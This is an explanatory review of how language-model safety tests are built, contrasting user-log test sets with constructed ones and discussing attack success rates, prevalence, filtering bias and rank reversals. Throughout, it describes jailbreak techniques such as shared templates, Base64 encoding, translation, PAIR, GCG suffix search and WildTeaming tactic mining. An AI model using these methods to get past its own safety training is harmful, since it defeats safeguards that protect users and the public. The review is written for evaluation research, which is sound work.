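# Naturally Occurring and Constructed Distribution Shifts in Language Model Safety Testing

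## What distribution shift means in safety testing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by continuing the text they receive. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. *Safety training* then teaches it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Developers typically do this by adjusting the model towards replies that human raters or another AI system preferred, as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt explain in *Jailbroken* (2023).

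A safety test checks how well that training worked. Evaluators send the model prompts and judge its replies. The prompts should be absent from the model's training, because a model can do well on familiar prompts and still fail on new ones. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, name the leakage of test questions into training as a cause of inflated scores. Researchers call a test set *held-out* when nobody used it in training. Wei and colleagues went further with one set of 317 prompts, which they did not look at until they had collected their data, so that they could not tune their attacks to it.

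Prompts held out from training can still closely resemble the training prompts. Suppose a developer shuffles 10,000 prompts, trains on 9,000 and tests on the other 1,000. The test prompts are new to the model, but they come from the same writers and cover the same topics in much the same phrasing. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on similar prompts, but users may send different ones.

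A *distribution shift* is a difference between the prompts a model trained on and the prompts it receives later, in a test or in use. The idea is older than chatbots. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of a translation system that learned mostly from news articles and then has to translate social media comments. A human would call it the same task, but the language is more informal. In the most general definition, a shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data, p, and the distribution of the test data, q. The same work calls that definition too broad to be useful in practice.

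Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of data sets for studying such shifts, offer something more usable. They treat any source of data as a mixture of groups:

P = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + q₃P₃ + …

Each numbered P describes one group's data, and each q is that group's share of the whole. A shift can happen because the test contains groups that training lacked, as when a hospital adopts a diagnostic model that learned from other hospitals' patients. It can also happen because the same groups appear in new proportions. For a chatbot, the groups might be homework questions, role-play, medical worries and text in code. Koh and colleagues note that the two cases overlap, since a group may be present in training but very rare. Both cases cause difficulty because training reduces the average error over the training mixture, and, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025)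 sets out formally, a model that does well on that average may do much worse on the average over a different mixture.

Evaluators who have both the training and test prompts can check whether there is a shift between them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The first is to label every prompt with a category of harm and compare each category's share of the two sets. The second is to train a classifier to predict which set a prompt came from, based on a numerical summary of the prompt. A score near 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, while a score near 1 means it can almost always tell the sets apart. As a control, evaluators can split the training set in two and run the same comparison on the halves, which should give a score of about 0.5. Outsiders can seldom run these checks for a leading commercial model because, as *WildTeaming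 at Scale* (2024) points out, the developers keep their safety-training data private.

### Why refusals may not carry over

A language model can understand a strange prompt and still respond to it less cautiously. Wei and colleagues propose that this happens because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, a problem they call mismatched generalisation. As a result, the model can read and act on some inputs for which it never saw an example of refusing. Their clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn Base64 during pretraining, but safety training probably contains no requests in it. A request in Base64 may therefore get a helpful answer where the same request in plain English would be refused. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the diagnosis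 three years later, arguing that safety training uses relatively little data and is prone to overfit to the patterns in it.

This is only probable because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the commercial models they studied. They also describe a second cause of failure, competing objectives. Developers train a model to be helpful and to continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict, for instance by requiring the reply to begin with an enthusiastic yes. This kind of failure does not require an unfamiliar prompt, so a failure on an unfamiliar prompt does not by itself prove that the unfamiliarity caused it.

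A shift can also occur without a hostile user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists very long inputs and many-turn conversations among the shifts that are hard for language models, and people produce both in ordinary work. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) examines prompts that can get past safety training even though they were generated without adversarial intent.

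### From natural to constructed

A *log-based test set* is a sample of conversations that real users had with a deployed system. Researchers have published several collections of such conversations, including WildChat. A *constructed test set* consists of prompts that evaluators wrote, generated or transformed for the test. For example, someone locked out of a garden shed might type "lost the padlock key again, how do i get it off", and that message could end up in a log-based set. For a constructed set, an evaluator might write "How can a person open a padlock without the key?", then rewrite it as a line from a stage play, or spell it backwards, to see whether the reply changes.

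In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make nearly the same distinction for photographs. They call a shift natural if the images are unmodified and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Deliberate changes give the tester more control, as Koh and colleagues say of synthetic image sets. If only the spelling of a prompt changes, the spelling explains the different reply. The cause is harder to identify in a log, where the topic, tone, length and user's intentions all vary together.

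Natural prompts can be harmful. Logs contain many attempts at a *jailbreak*, a prompt worded to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *In-the-wild jailbreaks* are those that users wrote for their own purposes and researchers later found in logs or on public forums. A constructed prompt can be as plain as the original padlock question.

Naturally occurring and constructed shifts are the two ends of a scale, and a random sample of logs is at the natural end. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI pick user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each one together with the conversation that led up to it. Users chose what to ask and how to word it, and their habits set how often each kind of prompt appears. Even this sample doesn't cover all traffic, because it leaves out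 business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Selecting logs for difficulty moves a test set one step from a naturally occurring shift toward a constructed one. OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* are production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Users wrote all of the text, but the mix of prompts no longer matches production traffic. Similarly, the makers of one image collection that Taori and colleagues study downloaded ordinary photographs and kept the ones that a particular image classifier got wrong. Such sets are hard by design for the model that failed on them, but how hard they are for a later model is an open question.

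Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, built a test set further removed from the logs. They gathered 1,405 jailbreaks that users had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open data sets. Many are templates, with a long preamble to which a user adds a question. For the test, the researchers had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They combined each question with each of 55 jailbreaks and ran every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. Although the jailbreaks are real, quite possibly no user ever sent one with the question it was paired with in the test.

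*WildTeaming at Scale* keeps the tactics from user-written jailbreaks but discards the users' wording. It uses GPT-4 to split each jailbreak into a plain request and the tactics wrapped around it, such as opening with a content warning or passing the request off as a joke. Another language model then writes a new prompt from a different request and a few of these tactics, in combinations that perhaps nobody had tried.

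Strings that no person wrote are at the constructed end of the range. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for text that makes a model comply when an attacker adds it to a request. Such text is often gibberish to a human reader.

As test sets move from naturally occurring to constructed, they first lose the natural proportions of different kinds of prompts. This happens as soon as evaluators select for difficulty, even though the prompts still look entirely real. A test set can therefore resemble everyday traffic without indicating how common any of its prompts are in real use.

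### What the scores count

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful test prompts to which a model gives a harmful answer; lower is safer. Some evaluators report the complement. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, a testing framework from Singapore's government technology agency, use the share of safe replies as a safety score. In the notation that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), evaluators begin with n plain harmful requests P, alter each one with a transformation τ, send the result to a model L, and have a judge J, human or automatic, mark each reply 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case, with one reply per request:

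attack success rate = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(P)); P)

The judge compares the reply with the original request, regardless of how τ disguised it. If τ leaves the request unchanged, the formula gives a baseline for direct requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues find the name "attack success rate" misleading, because the rate usually counts requests that were answered at least once, not individual attacks, and papers differ in how many tries each request gets. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In one of their examples, p = 0.01 and K = 392, so the same model and request can have a success rate of 1% or 98% depending on the counting rule. Papers also differ in what they count as success. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic response, whereas Shen and colleagues require an answer to the request and do not count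 a general description of the subject.

A model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Evaluators can guard against this by also counting *false refusals*, which are refusals of harmless requests. The training data that accompany *WildTeaming at Scale* include benign prompts that resemble harmful ones in form, to discourage false refusals. A simple example of such a prompt would be "How do I kill a frozen program?"

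*Prevalence* is how often a kind of prompt or failure occurs in a stated stream of traffic. Williams and colleagues express it per 100,000 turns of conversation. Its denominator is everything that passed through the system, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, whereas the denominator of attack success rate is the number of harmful prompts that evaluators chose to include.

### Three questions a test can answer

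People run safety tests to learn how often a model fails in use, whether anyone can make it fail, and which of two models or safety methods is safer. A test set that suits one of these questions may give misleading answers to another.

To estimate how often a model fails in use, a test needs prompts in roughly the proportions in which users send them. The model must also behave in the test as it would in deployment, which researchers call ecological validity. A random sample of logs is the obvious source of prompts for this purpose, but it is poor for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 turns, a sample of 10,000 turns will miss it about nine times in ten. Williams and colleagues therefore use log samples to estimate frequencies and keep traditional evaluations for stress-testing.

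One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can be made to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues describe *red teaming*, the practice of deliberately provoking bad behaviour, as sometimes serving as this kind of "existence proof". Constructed prompts suit this purpose because evaluators can test inputs that a log sample might never include. But a hundred failed attempts do not rule out that another would succeed, and Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not imply zero risk. They add that a poor score does not make a product unsafe to release, since measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. A 60% success rate on disguised requests also does not mean that the model will fail at that rate after launch.

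Deciding which of two methods is safer is arguably the hardest of the three, though it looks like the easiest. Both methods need the same number of tries per request, for the reason given above. Chouldechova and colleagues liken using different numbers to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. The judge must also catch harmful replies and wrongly flag harmless ones at the same rates on both models. The same researchers give a hypothetical case in which two models each give harmful replies half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge catches 90% of one model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, that model's measured rate of harmful replies is 60%. If it catches 76% of the other's and wrongly flags 16%, the measured rate is 46%, so the second model appears safer even though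 both are equally harmful.

Even with flawless judging, the answer can turn on the mix of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to state that mix in advance, along with what counts as success and what constraints the attacker works under. Invented numbers show why:

| Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1% | 3% |
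| Encoded requests | 60% | 10% |
| Test set, half plain and half encoded | 30.5% | 6.5% |
| Traffic, 1 harmful request in 1,000 encoded | 1.06% | 3.01% |

Method B does much better than Method A on the test set and well below it in traffic, and both results are correct. When two tests rank the same methods in opposite orders, the result is called a *rank reversal*. The traffic row is the relevant one for an operator worried about the harmful requests that users ordinarily send. But an attacker who has learned that encoding works will encode every request, so the relevant figures for him are 60% and 10%, however rare encoded requests are among other users.

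## How test sets are drawn from user logs and shared jailbreaks

A user's message to a chatbot becomes a test item only if the user agreed to share it and it remains in the dataset after personal details are removed and the messages are sampled, filtered and labelled. Messages are lost at every step, and the losses are rarely random.

### The main collections

Developers keep their own logs private. For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They published only aggregate rates, so outsiders cannot read the conversations or draw a new sample from them.

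Researchers without such access have to attract their own users. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI programs, to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversations. Three quarters of the conversations were with GPT-3.5, and there are none with GPT-4 from July to October 2023, when the researchers suspended that service to save money. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Nearly half were with a single open model, Vicuna-13B. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a much smaller sample from Vicuna's public demo, with each prompt labelled as toxic or not and an extra label for jailbreaks.

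Shen and colleagues gathered the "Do Anything Now" collection from forums and prompt-sharing sites. Unlike a user log, it contains prompts that people posted for others to use, and nobody knows how often anyone sent each one to a model.

| Collection | Compiled by | Size | Period | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT production sample | Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations | August 2025 to March 2026 | Users who let OpenAI use their data |
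| WildChat | Zhao and colleagues | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023 to May 2024 | 204,736 internet addresses |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Zheng and colleagues | 1,000,000 conversations | April to August 2023 | 210,479 internet addresses |
| ToxicChat | Lin and colleagues | 10,166 labelled prompts | 30 March to 12 April 2023 | Visitors to the Vicuna demo |
| "Do Anything Now" | Shen and colleagues | 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks | December 2022 to December 2023 | 7,308 accounts, of which 803 shared jailbreaks |

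The public collections in the table are all more than two years old. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but needs heavy cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, removed 677,000 conversations that came from 3,099 addresses. The remaining 2.5 million still had huge spikes in daily volume towards the end that did not look like people chatting. The study therefore used only conversations from before September 2024, which excluded most of the newer material.

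Logs of *agentic* use, in which a model works through a task with tools such as a code editor or a browser, are harder to turn into tests. The model's next action depends on files and services outside the conversation, so a transcript alone is not enough to replay a session. Williams and colleagues used roughly 120,000 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, all from OpenAI's own employees and limited to those for which the company had the full state of the code. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, call for public data sets of this kind and explain why WildChat is a poor substitute. In their sample of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, about two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

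### Who the users are and what they agree to

The visitors to these sites were not typical chatbot users. Zheng and colleagues attracted visitors with a regularly updated ranking of models, and they describe most of their users as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest ones. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts cluster near the beginning. People testing a new model may well start with provocations they would never send to the assistant they use at work.

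WildChat's users needed no account, and people shared the link on Reddit. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the anonymity attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. They also warn that Hugging Face's technical audience may have inflated the share of coding questions, though in a sample of 1,000 conversations they found only 6.7% on coding and 61.9% on creative or assisted writing. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software were the largest group of topics. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, also revealed a cluster of requests for Midjourney image prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The topics differed even though both services were free, required no registration and ran during the same months of 2023, so the content of a test set drawn from user logs depends a good deal on which website the logs came from.

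Consent requirements exclude a different set of people. WildChat's visitors had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a second window that the researchers could publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M relied on the site's terms of use. Sheahan and Carroll point out that conversations people volunteer for release may under-represent sensitive uses. Someone worried about a symptom might leave when asked for consent, while someone who wants explicit fiction without registering might accept. Health questions would then be under-represented and explicit fiction over-represented, and no single correction would fix both.

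How people come to share their conversations can greatly affect how many harmful messages a dataset contains. Using OpenAI's moderation tool, Zhao and colleagues flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. In ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had chosen to share, they flagged 0.16%, about a fortieth of the WildChat rate. The groups of users differed in other ways too, but people's choice of what to share probably explains part of the gap.

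Production logs only partly avoid the volunteer problem. Besides the users who opted out and the other exclusions already described, Williams and colleagues left out employee traffic and all API traffic. The API is what other companies' software uses to send prompts to OpenAI's models, and attackers who automate their attempts would probably use it too.

Researchers then remove personal details, and their method affects what remains in the test set. Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses in ten languages. Lin and colleagues replaced such details with placeholders, and Zheng and colleagues tried to delete any conversation that contained them. If a placeholder replaces the name in a request to find out where a particular woman lives, the request is still recognisable as a privacy threat, although the prompt now has an odd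 blank in it. The deletion rule removes the whole request, along with most others aimed at a named private person.

### Sampling, filtering and labelling

A uniform sample of conversations gives heavy users more weight. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 uses of one jailbreak copied from the internet, but only 211 users had sent it, an average of about 18 times each. This jailbreak would look far more popular in a sample of conversations than in a sample of users. Zheng and colleagues noticed groups of near-identical prompts that someone had probably submitted by script. They deliberately kept these prompts because the scripts were part of the real traffic.

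In the forum collection, a jailbreak that thousands of people tried can count once, the same as one that nobody used. Shen and colleagues relied on users' tags on their own posts to identify jailbreaks, and three people who checked 400 prompts found the tags reliable. About 9% of the collected prompts are jailbreaks, but that share depends on where the researchers looked. For example, they included a Reddit community devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT and treated every submission there as a potential jailbreak. People presumably post the prompts that worked for them, so failed attempts are largely missing.

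The same log can yield quite different datasets depending on how it is filtered. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of ordinary conversations that go wrong, kept only WildChat's English transcripts, then dropped immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial or explicit. This suits the study's purpose but discards most of what a safety tester would look for. Lin and colleagues wanted toxic prompts for ToxicChat and kept them, but removed non-English text, non-ASCII characters (which include accented letters and emoji) and prompts of fewer than three words. They also took only the first message of each conversation, so if a user worked up to a harmful request over six messages, ToxicChat could contain only the harmless first one.

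Labelling 10,000 prompts by hand is slow, so Lin and colleagues automated part of the work. Four of them first labelled 720 prompts together. They then compared those labels with scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, and found that prompts with very low scores were almost always harmless. They chose a cut-off that would have missed 1 toxic prompt in 48 and used it to accept 4,668 of the next 7,599 prompts as non-toxic without reading them. Two people read each remaining prompt and settled disagreements by discussion. In the finished set, 7.1% of the prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks.

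This use of a classifier was cautious because it set aside only prompts that looked very safe. Selecting the prompts that a classifier flags as harmful is riskier, because the test set then lacks the harmful prompts that the classifier misses. When Lin and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on their human-labelled test prompts, it caught only 11.7% of the toxic ones. Zheng and colleagues give examples that an early version of the tool missed, including a request for a racist remark in the form of two lines of code.

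Adding a second classifier catches more toxic messages but may still miss some. Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's tool and Detoxify on WildChat's user messages. OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, Detoxify flagged 8.12%, and both flagged 3.73%. On inspection, most of the messages flagged by only one tool were toxic. Together, the tools flagged 10.46% of messages. If every flag were correct and the tools missed toxic messages independently, the true rate would be about 8.12 × 6.05 / 3.73, or 13%. Real classifiers tend to miss the same difficult cases, so the two tools may have missed more than this estimate implies.

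A tool's blind spots can affect a test twice if the tool both selects the prompts and scores the replies. For a small safety benchmark, Zheng and colleagues selected 50 jailbreak attempts from their log, defining an attempt as a conversation in which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged a user's message. They then used the same tool to decide whether each model's reply was harmful. Any harmful reply the tool missed would make the model look safer than it was.

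### The WildTeaming filter

*WildTeaming at Scale* searched for jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two logs of about a million conversations each. The researchers started with single-exchange conversations and kept those in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged either the prompt or the reply, because the tool sometimes misses a harmful prompt but flags the reply. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt only if Llama Guard, a different moderation classifier, labeled the new reply harmful. This left about 16,850 prompts, 7,873 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 8,981 from WildChat, or roughly 0.8% of the conversations in the two logs.

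The small model is meant to filter out plain requests. Even light safety training should teach a model to refuse an undisguised request for help with a crime, so if a harmful prompt still succeeds, its wording may have bypassed the training. This inference is imprecise because a lightly trained model will answer some plain requests, which are then mistaken for jailbreaks. It will also refuse or misunderstand some prompts that would have worked on a more capable model, which is one reason to expect few encoded requests among the prompts that remain. The restriction to single exchanges also excludes about 41% of WildChat's conversations, including any jailbreaks that need several messages.

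The effect on proportions is simple to write down. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the shares of different types of harmful prompt in the log, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the chance that a prompt of each type passes every step of the filter. After filtering, the share of the first type is:

q₁s₁ / (q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …)

In an invented example, a log contains 900 plain harmful requests and 100 that use role-play, and the filter keeps 2% of the plain requests and 40% of the role-play requests. That leaves 18 plain requests and 40 with role-play, so role-play rises from 10% of the harmful prompts to 69%. A reader cannot recover the original proportions from the remaining 58 prompts alone, because they don't show the filter's pass rates. Measuring those rates would require labeling an unfiltered sample.

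This matters little for the researchers' own purpose, which was to collect as wide a variety of tactics as possible and combine them into new attacks. They read about 200 of the surviving prompts, listed 35 tactics, and had GPT-4 look for these and for new ones in the rest. But the percentages they give for the most common tactics are based on GPT-4's labels of prompts that beat Tulu2-7B, so they don't estimate how often users try each tactic.

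### How a model's refusals shape its log

Users who get what they asked for have no reason to rephrase. After a refusal, they may reword the request, paste in a jailbreak, or give up and go elsewhere. The log of a permissive model is therefore likely to contain many plain harmful requests and few workarounds, while the log of a strict model is likely to contain more workarounds from the users who stay.

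The figures that Zheng and colleagues report for individual models only partly support the idea that people took jailbreak attempts to the models that answered them. Vicuna-33B gave a flagged reply in 95% of the conversations that counted as jailbreak attempts, and such attempts made up 23% of all its conversations. For Llama-2-13B-chat, which had safety training, the corresponding figures were 6% and 3%. But Vicuna-13B gave a flagged reply in 85% of attempts, and attempts made up only 3% of its conversations. Vicuna-13B was the site's default model, so it may have received more casual visitors, and a few people running scripts could also have inflated the count for Vicuna-33B.

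To learn how a refusal affects someone's next conversation, researchers have to follow that person over time. WildChat allows this to some extent because each conversation includes a hashed version of the user's IP address. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people form habits with chatbots, uses WildChat partly for this reason and notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has less information about its users.

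Changes to the deployed model also affect test sets drawn from its logs. In April and May 2023, WildChat had a higher rate of toxic replies than of toxic user messages. The reply rate fell sharply after June, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's 27 June update. This affects any filter that counts flagged replies, as WildTeaming's does. A subtly worded prompt from May could be selected if either the prompt or its reply was flagged, while the same prompt in August may have been selected only if the prompt itself was flagged.

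Longer conversations reflect the old model's behaviour, since each message responds to the reply before it. To estimate the resulting error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and others that people had held with GPT-5.4 itself, then compared the failure rates. In the worst category, the rates differed by about 2.5-fold. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related and only months apart, so the error could be considerably larger for WildChat, whose users were reacting to GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4.

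### Why Challenging Prompts do not represent the logs

OpenAI publishes each model's results on Challenging Prompts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. A production prompt enters the set only if an earlier model misbehaved on it, so the pass rate for each type of prompt in the formula above is roughly the earlier model's failure rate on that type. Types of prompt that the earlier model handled well are therefore nearly absent from the set, even if users send them every day.

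Chance also affects which prompts enter the set. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some prompts are included because of one unlucky reply. Running the same model again would produce fewer failures on those prompts, even though the model had not improved.

Williams and colleagues list results on Challenging Prompts next to the rates they later measured in production. These are some of the figures for GPT-5.1:

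| Category | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies in production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 |

The percentages on the left should be much higher, because the prompts are hard and production traffic is mostly harmless. But the factor is about 420 for harassment and hate and about 125 for sexual content, so dividing by a single number would not give the production rates. On Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as often on hate as on sexual content, while in production its sexual-content failures were more common. For extremism, the model passed every Challenging Prompt but still failed about twice in every 100,000 replies to real users, so no factor could convert one rate to the other.

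## How evaluators construct a distribution shift

Evaluators who build their own prompts can isolate the cause of a failure, which is hard to do with a log. They send a harmful request as it stands, send it again with one change, and compare the two replies. In the notation for attack success rate, the effect of a change τ over n requests is:

effect of τ = (1/n) × Σ [J(L(τ(P)); P) − J(L(P); P)]

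The formula compares each request with its own transformed version, so it does not matter that some requests are easier to refuse than others. This control is the main reason to construct a test set. The control depends on τ changing only what the evaluators meant to change, and some methods come much closer to that than others.

### Rewording the request

The mildest method is rewording, in which evaluators write several versions of a plain request while keeping its meaning fixed. *Mood Matters* (2026) takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, all phrased as commands, and has a language model write seven versions of each that differ in grammatical mood, tense or voice. "Open this padlock" might become "How did people open this padlock?" If a model refuses the first and answers the second, the grammar is the likely cause, although a question about the past is arguably a milder request.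 The harmless requests are there to check for false refusals. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) focuses on false refusals, using paraphrases to find small changes of wording at which a model switches from answering to refusing.

Evaluators can also set the size of the shift. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) instructs a model to rewrite a text at three levels. The first level keeps every entity, event and action, the second may drop one of them, and the third may drop any number. By the third level the content has changed along with the wording, so a different reply could be due to either.

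*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) points out that using a safety-trained model to reword harmful requests biases the test set towards milder ones, because the model refuses or distorts the requests that the test needs. The study therefore prepared all its versions in advance, using tools without a safety filter where it could, such as machine translation, which never refuses. For indirect questions, it used the open model DeepSeek-V3 with instructions that suppress refusal, then checked that the intent was preserved. The final set contained 370 harmful requests in five wordings each, or 1,850 prompts, and every model received identical text.

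It is hard to reword a request without changing its meaning. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) started with 97 harmful requests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused more than 95% of these in their original wording. A program then altered the requests with seven operations. It could swap words for near-synonyms, insert or delete an adjective or adverb, switch between first and third person, paraphrase the whole sentence, or replace the social group named in a request with another. The program often applied several operations in a row and discarded results that were ungrammatical or had drifted too far from the original, which left 1,836 prompts.

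Automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but apparently answered a reworded one. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases the rewording had changed the harmful intent, and in many of the others the reply did not really comply.

Most rewordings preserved the prompt's harmful intent. In a separate sample of 150 altered prompts, 134 kept it, compared with 88 of the 312 apparent failures. A well-behaved model will answer a prompt that has lost its harmful meaning, so faulty rewordings accumulate among the apparent failures. Evaluators can therefore find that nearly all prompts in a random sample are sound and still have a list of failures that is mostly wrong. The 19 confirmed cases show that wording alone could still get past two leading models of 2026, but they are too few to rank the seven operations.

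### Templates, translation and encoding

Templates, the reusable preambles that many users share as jailbreaks, leave the words of the request unchanged. Evaluators can put any request into any template and compare the result with the bare request. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, did this with 160 questions, which they asked directly and through 17 kinds of attack. These are some of their attack success rates, for models that are now old:

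| Form of the question | Vicuna | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 52% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| In a popular user-written template | 99% | 0% | 99% | 62% |
| In Base64 | 15% | 0% | 14% | 49% |
| In Zulu | 18% | 14% | 79% | 76% |

Llama 3 answered direct questions about as often as GPT-4 did, but its developers may have trained it to refuse this widely shared template. Without the direct questions as a baseline, the template row would make Llama 3 look like by far the safest model.

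The comparison measures the effect of the template as a whole, because length, role-play and formatting instructions all changed at once. The direct questions averaged about 15 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while prompts in the user-written templates averaged 677. Evaluators who want to know which changes mattered have to remove them one at a time.

Encoding changes every character of a request by a fixed rule and preserves its meaning exactly, while translation preserves it approximately. In both cases, a low attack success rate is ambiguous because the model may not have understood the request. Base64 cut the rate for Vicuna from 52% to 15%, but probably not by making the model safer. Chu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was vulnerable because it was capable enough to read such text. Evaluators can test comprehension by sending harmless questions in the same encoding.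 If the model can't answer those either, a low attack success rate is not evidence of good safety training.

### Attacks from models, searches and paid people

Evaluators can also give a language model a harmful request and let it write the attack. In PAIR, one such method, an attacking model writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and the attacker revises its prompt until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. The request is supposed to stay the same, but everything else can vary, including the number of attempts. The method produces fluent prompts, each adapted to the target. A success proves that this kind of persuasion can work, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt was responsible.

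Rewriting a request can also change what it asks for. One example in *WildTeaming at Scale* begins as a request for a script that corrupts a computer's hard drive. The attacking model rewrites it as a request for a temporary disruption that does no permanent damage. A model that answers the rewritten request has not necessarily failed on the original.

Search methods keep the original request and optimise the text around it. GCG, developed by Zou and colleagues, repeatedly replaces tokens in an added string to make the target model more likely to begin its reply by complying. It needs access to the model's internal calculations and a lot of computing time. Chu and colleagues needed about 36 hours per model to attack their 160 questions with it. AutoDAN instead starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.

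An optimised string is fitted to one model. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 51% of questions when the search ran on Llama 3 itself. When Chu and colleagues reused strings optimised on Vicuna, it succeeded on only 27%, below the 39% for asking directly. A successful search is good evidence that the targeted model can produce a harmful reply, but comparing two models with strings optimised on only one of them would unfairly make that one look less safe.

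Evaluators have less control over the prompts when they pay people to attack a model. They choose the people, the target and the instructions, and may assign a topic, but each attacker decides what to write. The attackers write in ordinary human language and have a reason to keep trying. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports an average of 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt in 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set that includes attacks by crowdworkers, and 6.3 in its own prompts from user logs. The researchers had already filtered the log prompts for ones that beat a safety-trained model, so the difference does not show that paid attackers are less inventive than ordinary users. What paid attackers find depends on their skill and instructions, and their prompts don't indicate how often anyone would try the same thing unpaid.

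### The mix is the evaluator's choice

The main drawback of constructing prompts is that evaluators decide how many of each kind to include. SORRY-Bench, the benchmark that supplied Moshood and colleagues' requests, applies 20 changes to each of 440 unsafe requests. *MAGIC* (2026) lists six that alter the writing style, five that add a form of persuasion, four that encode the text and five that translate it. If every change counts equally, a fifth of the altered prompts are in a code or cipher. The builders could have included two encodings or ten, and the same model would have received a different average score. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 tactics to each of 125 requests, so a tactic that one user tried counts as much as one that thousands tried.

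The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of changes. Chu and colleagues wrote or selected ten questions for each of 16 categories. When they asked the questions directly, the models answered 6% of those on hate and harassment and 94% of those that involved hiding the use of AI. The overall rate of 41% weights the 16 categories equally, and nobody knows whether users' forbidden questions are spread evenly across them.

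Even a technical setting can change the mix of requests in a test set. Moshood and colleagues required each altered prompt to differ by a minimum amount from the original and from other versions of it. A low minimum would have left 11,081 prompts covering all 97 requests, while a high one would have left 205 prompts covering 48. They chose a value in between, which dropped ten requests.

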